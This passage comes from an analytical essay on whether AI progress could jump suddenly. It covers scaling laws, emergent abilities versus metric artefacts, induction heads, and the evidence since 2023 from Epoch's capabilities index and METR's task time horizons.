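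The gain may also be smaller when data have a long tail. In Michaud's model, a random sample gives a data exponent of a/(1+a), because most of the examples are of common skills. If a laboratory could supply the same number of examples of every skill, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to the amount of data, and the exponent would be a. At a = 0.3, halving the reducible loss would then take 10 times as much data instead of 20. The curve would be steeper but still a power law, because a long tail of rare skills would remain to be learned.

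Experiments confirm that selection matters, though they don't test that exponent. Neumann and Gros describe work by Ruoss and colleagues in which a network solved chess puzzles better when trained on evenly sampled positions than when trained on positions sampled as often as people reach them. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling by dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

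Synthetic data can make the curve flatter or steeper. If a generator never produces patterns rarer than the thousandth most common, a model trained only on its output stops improving once it has learned those thousand, even with more data. If a tenth of the data are real, the rarer patterns appear a tenth as often as in purely real data, so the loss stays flat while the dataset grows tenfold and only then starts falling again. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues analyse this kind of collapse as a change in the scaling law in *A Tale of Tails* (2024).

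A generator that concentrates on rare patterns could steepen the scaling curve, but it needs a source of correct answers. In a board game, the rules provide one. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, since the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Self-play can therefore generate the kind of informative examples that pruning selects from existing data.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Go is the usual example of self-play breaking a trend. AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play, and its later successors learned from self-play alone. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far these systems departed from earlier progress, and the answer depended on how progress was measured.

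Christiano first measured progress in stones, the handicap unit of Go, and estimated that programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. An early version of AlphaGo was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the best programs from four years earlier, which is close to that trend. DeepMind then improved the system by about 8 more stones. Christiano estimated that this put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, with about 3 of those due to extra compute, and suggested that it was perhaps six years ahead of schedule.

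Yudkowsky suspected that the unit had been chosen in hindsight to make the result seem predictable, and he thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo. The final system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for the extra hardware used during play and for the way self-play exaggerates rating gaps, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts counts jumps of about ten years or more, so this one would only just qualify.

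Christiano attributes it to spending. Very few people had worked on Go, and AlphaGo involved far more engineering than any earlier attempt, so there were easy gains left to find. Chess offers a rough check, because people had put much more effort into chess programs. Yudkowsky couldn't recall anyone saying that AlphaZero had broken the trend there. This supports Christiano's explanation only weakly, since DeepMind was aiming for a general method in chess rather than maximum strength, and neither man was sure of the data.

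The Hex results suggest how a sudden jump can occur even under a smooth scaling law. Strength at self-play may rise steadily with compute, but DeepMind came to Go with a new method and a far larger budget than any earlier project. It passed quickly through the lower part of the curve, which nobody had explored more slowly. Christiano accepts that AI's ability to improve AI would grow extremely fast if it developed the way AlphaZero did. He doubts that it will, because AI is now a large industry in which many people are already looking for such gains.

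### Is better data the likeliest source of a jump?

The gradualist in the thread under Kosoy's review suggested two sources of better data that could cause a jump before AGI: formal proofs on a wide range of topics, and very large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment that demands general reasoning. Go shows that such a jump is possible, but practice games cost almost nothing, the rules determined exactly who won, and little had been invested in Go programs before. In mathematics and programming, practice also costs little and results can often be scored as reliably, but companies are already spending heavily on both. In most other work, practice is slow and success is hard to score.

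A jump in general ability would also require skills learned from the generated data to carry over to other tasks, as the commenter hoped. So far, this transfer has been unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

A jump could also come from a new network design rather than better data. A design with a steeper exponent could produce a jump worth several years of progress if people discovered it late, and the move from LSTMs to transformers is a partial precedent. Generated data has a practical advantage, because a laboratory can use it to train an existing model further without repeating the pretraining. That makes it a good candidate for causing a fast change, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the likeliest cause. Reinforcement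 learning on language models is the closest case so far, and companies have raised the compute for it in steps. A tenfold step between two models could produce a noticeable jump even when the underlying curve is smooth.

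## Does a smooth fall in loss give a smooth rise in ability?

A model's abilities may change suddenly even if compute grows steadily and the loss falls smoothly with it. Suppose a task takes ten steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time (0.80^10). The completion rate rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. A model that is already fairly reliable at each step can therefore go from rarely completing the task to routinely completing it as its accuracy per step improves.

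A step with a loss of q nats succeeds with probability e^(−q), so a task with n such steps succeeds with probability e^(−nq). Each row of the table has half the loss per step of the row above it. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

| Loss per step (nats) | Success on one step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Success on ten steps | Success on 100 steps |
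|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 0.1 | 88% | 29% |

The longer task becomes possible later, but its success rate rises no more steeply on a logarithmic axis. For a task of any length, going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss per step to fall by a factor of 22. If that loss fell by 34% a year, the rate estimated earlier for fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, this would take more than seven years. The need to get every step right therefore explains a long wait followed by visible progress, but it produces a fast jump only if the loss on the steps that matter falls much faster than the average loss. This calculation doesn't apply to a model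 that notices and repairs its own mistakes, because one wrong step no longer ruins the result.

Small reductions in loss add up over a long text. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats per token lowers the total for 1,000 tokens by 10 nats, which makes the text e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable. This ratio doesn't show how much more useful the model has become. The 10 nats might be spread evenly, making every token 1% more likely, or they might all come from one token whose probability rises from 1 in 22,000 to near certainty. If that token is the answer to a problem, the model has gone from almost never solving the problem to almost always solving it, while its average loss has fallen by only 0.01 nats.

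### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which scores seemed to jump. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at 10^23 FLOP.

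MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, showed a similar pattern. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, a network of the same general kind trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later did better than chance.

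A jump on these charts needn't be quick in calendar time. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, an increase that would take about 19 months if compute grew fivefold a year. The chart has no model between the two, so it can't show whether ability rose suddenly or steadily.

Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring method caused the apparent jumps in ability. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They accepted that giving no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly right.

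### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the way answers were scored explained most reported cases of emergent abilities. Its mathematical model is the e^(−nq) formula above, with q falling as a power law in model size. Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in another way. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1.

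"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only a completely correct answer counted, performance on longer answers jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

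Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. The researchers also deliberately produced an emergent ability in networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images reconstructed within a fixed error jumped.

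The usual reply is that all-or-nothing metrics often measure what people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong character may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends on both a metric's mathematical form and what it shows about mastery of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that some emergent abilities may be real.

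This result matters more for prediction than for smoothness. If the loss per step follows a known curve, a developer whose models complete only 0.03% of ten-step tasks can already calculate when later models will start to succeed. Users would still see a jump in ability, but the developer would have had warning.

### Thresholds in the loss itself

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss rather than model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same score on each of the twelve tests.

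On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it can improve when a model becomes less confident in wrong answers without getting better at choosing the right one.

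This is good evidence against the view that every threshold comes from the metric. But scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2 nats, so the curves bend rather than jump. An observer who had seen only losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect progress. The 2.2 figure applies only to this text and tokenizer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability. But it also cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside the network.

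### Luck in training

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model of each size. But two models of the same size can turn out differently because training starts from random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had largely failed.

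As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trained one model per size might therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a fairly steady rise, depending on luck. The runs still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the split wasn't an artefact of requiring exact answers. One change was abrupt even across all the runs. No model succeeded until it had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and some models did very well as soon as that threshold was reached.

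Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for language they re-randomised the last layers of an existing 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 80 times and trained each copy further. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero because they failed to give answers in the required form. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At more than 20%, every copy scored roughly 25% or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10%.

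This test is limited because the copies shared most of their training and the main difficulty was the answer format. It still suggests a problem for forecasting, because a company normally trains its largest model once and couldn't tell from even a perfect forecast of the odds whether that model will have a particular ability.

### Induction heads and the bump in the curve

Some sudden changes have an identifiable cause inside the network. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens contribute to a prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token to the token after it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find what followed the current token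 last time and makes that continuation more likely. If an article has already mentioned "Councillor Abernathy", the next "Councillor" makes "Abernathy" more probable, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how well it uses context. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared within a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability improved at that time instead. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. In large models, the evidence that the heads cause it is mostly correlational.

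This change appears on the loss curve only as a small bump, even though repetition is so common in text that induction heads help predict a great many tokens. Most abilities affect far fewer tokens. Suppose a new mechanism cuts the loss on one token in 10,000 from 5 nats to 0.1. The probability the model gives those tokens rises from 0.7% to 90%, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve. Many such changes at different times add up to a smooth decline, which is also how the quantization model explains scaling laws.

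Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect these internal changes to luck in training. They examined Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starts each. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed tiny, then jumped between two saved copies of the model. The point in training when this happened varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

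They then copied attention patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. On an artificial task, supplying the right pattern in advance replaced long plateaus and sudden drops with smooth, almost immediate learning. MLP-Mixer, a design without ordinary attention, learned the pattern for that task about ten times as well as a transformer. So the suddenness partly reflects how transformers learn, and another architecture might acquire the same ability earlier or more gradually.

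Looking inside the network can also give earlier warning of a new ability than watching the loss. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), signs of a developing mechanism predicted when an ability would appear a median of 975 training steps ahead. The best possible rule based on loss predicted the timing about as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning. Such forecasts require access to the model during training, so they help the developer far more than the public.

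### A scaling curve without useful features

A falling loss may not show that a network is learning to represent the world in a useful way. The solvable model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully learns no features of its own, yet its loss follows the familiar power laws as long as the data has the right spectrum.

The spectrum reflects only the data's covariance, so a large model could be trained on meaningless data with the same spectrum as English text. Its loss would still follow a power law, and it would become very good at predicting the data, but it would have no ability that anyone would recognise as intelligent. A power law alone is therefore no evidence of useful representations. Ordinary transformers trained on data from Barkeshli's random graph also had a loss that followed a power law, though they learned only which arbitrary points were linked.

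This means we can't infer understanding from the shape of the curve, but the loss on real text is still informative. Text contains much that its covariance leaves out, such as the logic of a proof or the motive behind a character's lie, and a model eventually has to capture some of that to predict text well. The models that Du and colleagues trained on real text got better at exams as their loss fell. The connection between loss and ability comes from the content of the data, so a smooth curve in a new domain shows that a model is learning something there, but not that what it learns will be useful.

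The order in which networks learn may explain part of the gap. Nora Belrose and colleagues found in 2024 that networks learn simple statistics, such as averages and covariances, before more complex ones. If large language models do the same, the big early drops in loss may contribute less to ability than the small later ones. OpenAI expects something similar as its models approach the irreducible loss.

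### Can small models predict a large model's score?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that the score followed a simple trend in the loss on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped late, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Experimental details often changed the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that gave the models more answers to choose from. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in the second set, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. On a third test, measuring the loss on web text instead of code changed which of two training datasets looked better. The 39% therefore reflects common practice in these studies,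 and better methods might raise it.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law in the training budget describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, and they checked this on models with up to 17 billion parameters. Predicting the score directly worked better than predicting the loss first and then converting it, because errors in the two stages compound. The two results can both be right if popular tests tend to be the ones where scores improve predictably, but a forecaster worried about surprises has to consider other tests too.

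Poor tuning may account for some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, they could not see even the scaling law for loss, and it became accurate only with 256. They also assume that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities at the same loss, as the comparison of Llama and Mamba found. This pattern has exceptions, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a demonstration that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

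Where models with the same loss have similar abilities, a laboratory can learn what abilities to expect at a loss of 2.0 from any model that has already reached it. Forecasts of takeoff concern frontier models, which are the first to reach their loss, so there is no earlier model to learn from. Loss is therefore a less reliable guide to their abilities than to those of the models that follow.

### Single tasks, averages and economic use

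A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee that scores on any single task will rise smoothly, or at all. Some scores rise steadily from the start, others stay flat until a threshold, and a few fall. Forecasters therefore have to check each task separately, and they have almost no evidence to go on when every model still scores zero.

Averages over many tasks are much safer to extrapolate than scores on single tasks. Suppose that each of 100 tasks goes from complete failure to complete success at a different level of compute, and that these levels are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude. The average then rises by 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 17 points a year if compute grows fivefold annually, even though no single task improves gradually. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck, since a model with an independent 50% chance of acquiring each of 100 abilities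 will usually end up with between 40 and 60. Capability indices that combine many tests benefit from this averaging.

But averaging smooths out jumps only if the tasks don't all depend on the same thing. MMLU averages 57 subjects, yet its scores still showed one of the best-known jumps, probably because a model that can't handle multiple-choice questions fails in every subject at once. The four tests in Du's experiments had thresholds at about the same loss, though they differed in language and answer format. If a hundred tasks all required one skill that models lacked, such as noticing their own mistakes, the average score could jump as sharply as the score on any one task once models gained that skill.

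The economic use of AI also has thresholds. Suppose a person does a job for $10, an AI attempt costs $1, and fixing a failed attempt costs $30. The AI is cheaper only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. An employer choosing on cost would therefore keep the person as the AI improved from 40% to 65%, but would switch to the AI by the time it reached 75%. Costs differ between employers, so total use should rise more smoothly than use for any one job.

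The use of AI also depends on more than ability. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued in 2024 that perplexity hardly matters to users, and that cost and other barriers, rather than weak models, were keeping people from building many possible applications. Price matters a lot for a program that calls a model a hundred times for one task. Such barriers can spread the effects of a jump in ability over years. They can also lead to a sudden rise in use, if a fall in price or a change in the law lets businesses use abilities that have existed for some time.

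Whether economic use will grow smoothly is therefore the hardest thing to infer from the loss. Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task. If an AI can do 19 of them, the employer still needs a person for the last, so the number of people it can hire limits output. Once the AI can do the twentieth, the employer can run as many copies as it has chips for, although the average score over the 20 tasks has risen only from 95% to 100%. This is a version of Yudkowsky's nearly critical pile. Companies can soften the change by giving people the remaining tasks from many jobs, and the AI will lack different skills for different jobs. The economy as a whole would jump only if a large share of jobs needed the same missing skill before AI could do them.

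## Has AI progress in fact been smooth since 2023?

Thresholds, lucky training runs and all-or-nothing tasks could make AI's abilities jump while its loss falls smoothly. Researchers have tested most of the important models since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so we can check how often such jumps have happened.

### How big is a jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the past rate. It calls a jump moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100.

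Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. But the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound. Even in this selection, large, clear jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of data. Neither of the two AI cases had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

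The ten-year threshold is almost useless for recent AI because the field moves so fast. The main index of AI ability, described below, rises by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. Only 66 points separate Meta's small LLaMA-7B model of February 2023 from the best model of June 2026. The same measure still works if we count jumps in months of progress.

The result also depends on which past rate one uses. *The search for discontinuities* observes that a historical jump is often just the start of faster growth. In 1987, for example, a new superconductor beat the temperature record by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Someone who kept using the old rate would have counted repeated jumps, when the main change was in the growth rate. AI progress has also sped up, though by less.

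### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Its units are arbitrary, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date. Scores rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models such as o1, the first of which appeared in September 2024.

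The table follows the record score through the individual models in that analysis.

| Record holders | Dates | Record score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | March 2023 to February 2024 | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February to June 2024 | 126.5 to 130.0 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11 |
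| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro | August to December 2025 | 150.0 to 155.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 15 |

The record score hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, rose sharply in the second half of 2024, and has risen fairly steadily since. The largest step came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat the record set twelve weeks earlier by 6.6 points. At the old trend of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about ten months longer. o1 added 6 more points in December, and the two together put the record roughly a year and a half ahead of the old trend. The scores are uncertain (the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138), so the size of each step is approximate.

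The largest step since then was GPT-5.5 Pro's gain of 3.2 points in April 2026, which came about a month earlier than the new rate of 14 points a year would predict. The scores of all thirteen record-setting reasoning models lie within about two months' progress of a single straight line.

The change in rate mattered more than the jump. Extending the old rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a predicted record of about 142 for June 2026, which is 20 points too low. About half of that error comes from the jump and the rest from the faster rate since o1, whose share keeps growing. So progress was smooth for long stretches, but a forecast based on the one before September 2024 would have been far too low.

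Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. Two separate lines, with a one-off jump and then growth two to three times as fast, best described the index, a combined mathematics score and METR's measure of task length. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the data don't rule out that progress is still speeding up gradually instead of having changed pace once.

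A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they may exaggerate how much AI progress has sped up in general.

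### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times human testers on a set of software tasks, then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

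METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon in its original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth then sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons for four models, which imply the following doubling times.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
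| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last figure is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR needs tasks that a model can't do in order to find its limit. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, so a jump equal to half a year of progress could easily go undetected. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

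Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the climb from GPT-4 to o1 was through the easy range, yet it was slower than the later climb through the harder range, which makes the acceleration in the table harder to dismiss.

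*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. Epoch's index had shown no such slowdown by June 2026.

METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

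### Why the index is so straight

Epoch's index rises in a straight line and METR's horizon grows exponentially mostly because they use different units. METR's method treats each doubling of task length as about the same increase in difficulty, so if models' ability rises by a fixed amount every month, the horizon doubles at fixed intervals. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at an 80% success rate. If the index rises 8 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.5 months, and at 14 points a year, every 4.3 months. Both are close to what METR measured. People who call AI progress "linear" may therefore be describing the same progress as people who call it "exponential".

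Single benchmarks look much more abrupt than the index. Epoch AI's mathematics score shows why. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Equal gains in ability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Suppose a test consists of similar questions and the odds grow tenfold every year. A score that starts at 1% will rise to about 9% after one year, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. Most of the increase comes in the two middle years, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

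An index avoids this by combining tests of different difficulty. The mathematics score includes both tests that strong models have nearly mastered and the much harder FrontierMath. As models approach full marks on one test, they begin to solve problems on a harder one. The method estimates the ability that best explains all the results, so the score can keep rising after any one test stops being informative. Averaging also cancels some of the noise in individual tests.

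But an index may stay on trend even when an ability that affects only a few of its tests appears within months. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

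METR's data don't show the sudden leap that some people saw in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a horizon of roughly 16 hours for the model, at the upper edge of what METR could then measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours two months earlier, so a four-month doubling time would predict 17 hours. But the measurements are too noisy for this agreement to rule out a jump.

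Epoch's list of record-setting models doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does include Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. That model was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry as a whole. It scored 4.7 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out only twelve days earlier. At the recent rate of Anthropic's releases, that is over three months of progress. But it scored only 0.8 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and about half a point above Epoch's trend line.

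The jump was clearer in computer security. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic had given partner organisations early access to the model so that they could find and fix bugs. The count depends on how much the model was used as well as how capable it is, and a tool only slightly better than its predecessors could still uncover many years' backlog of bugs. The rise in disclosures would have been hard to predict from steady progress on a general index.

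Public releases also give a distorted picture of when abilities arrive. If a company makes three four-point improvements and releases them together, outsiders see a single twelve-point jump. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any public one. With these models included, METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), compared with about 1.7 without the most recent internal models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but the fuller data suggest a steeper slope.

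Unreleased models can also bias the slope. If a chart dates old models by their release and new ones by when the company finished them, it will steepen near the end even if progress hasn't sped up. A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which Naam thinks explains much of Anthropic's public record. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public model gained 12.5 points between November 2025 and June 2026, while the industry's record rose by 9.4, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain was catching up. These figures don't measure how much of the rest came from AI helping with the research.

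### Is progress slower in real work?

Naam mainly argues that the benchmark trends don't describe what AI can do in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often its AI completed real research tasks of various lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its own in November. From these, Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

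Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and METR recognised that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- to fourfold. At a doubling time of four months, AI in real work would then be seven or eight months behind the benchmarks, compared with about 20 months without the correction. Naam knows about the tenfold difference and stresses that the gap exceeds it, but the correction would still explain most of the gap.

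The 80% standard is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. If 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool breaks, the AI must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% fail for such reasons, no task is short enough to meet the standard. Naam has raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so the 16 minutes depend partly on his judgment.

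The rest of the gap probably reflects a weakness of benchmarks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work: a computer can score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, and few require the model to conserve a limited resource. Work in a company often starts with an unclear request and depends on what other people are doing. AI companies have trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so benchmarks made of such problems are likely to overstate how well the models do ordinary work.

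For takeoff, the growth rate matters more than the gap between the real and benchmark horizons. If the real horizon is a fixed fraction of the benchmark horizon, real work follows the same curve with a delay. Naam argues that real work doesn't follow that curve, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027, a well-known forecast of fast takeoff, would predict. If Naam is right, the benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as its level.

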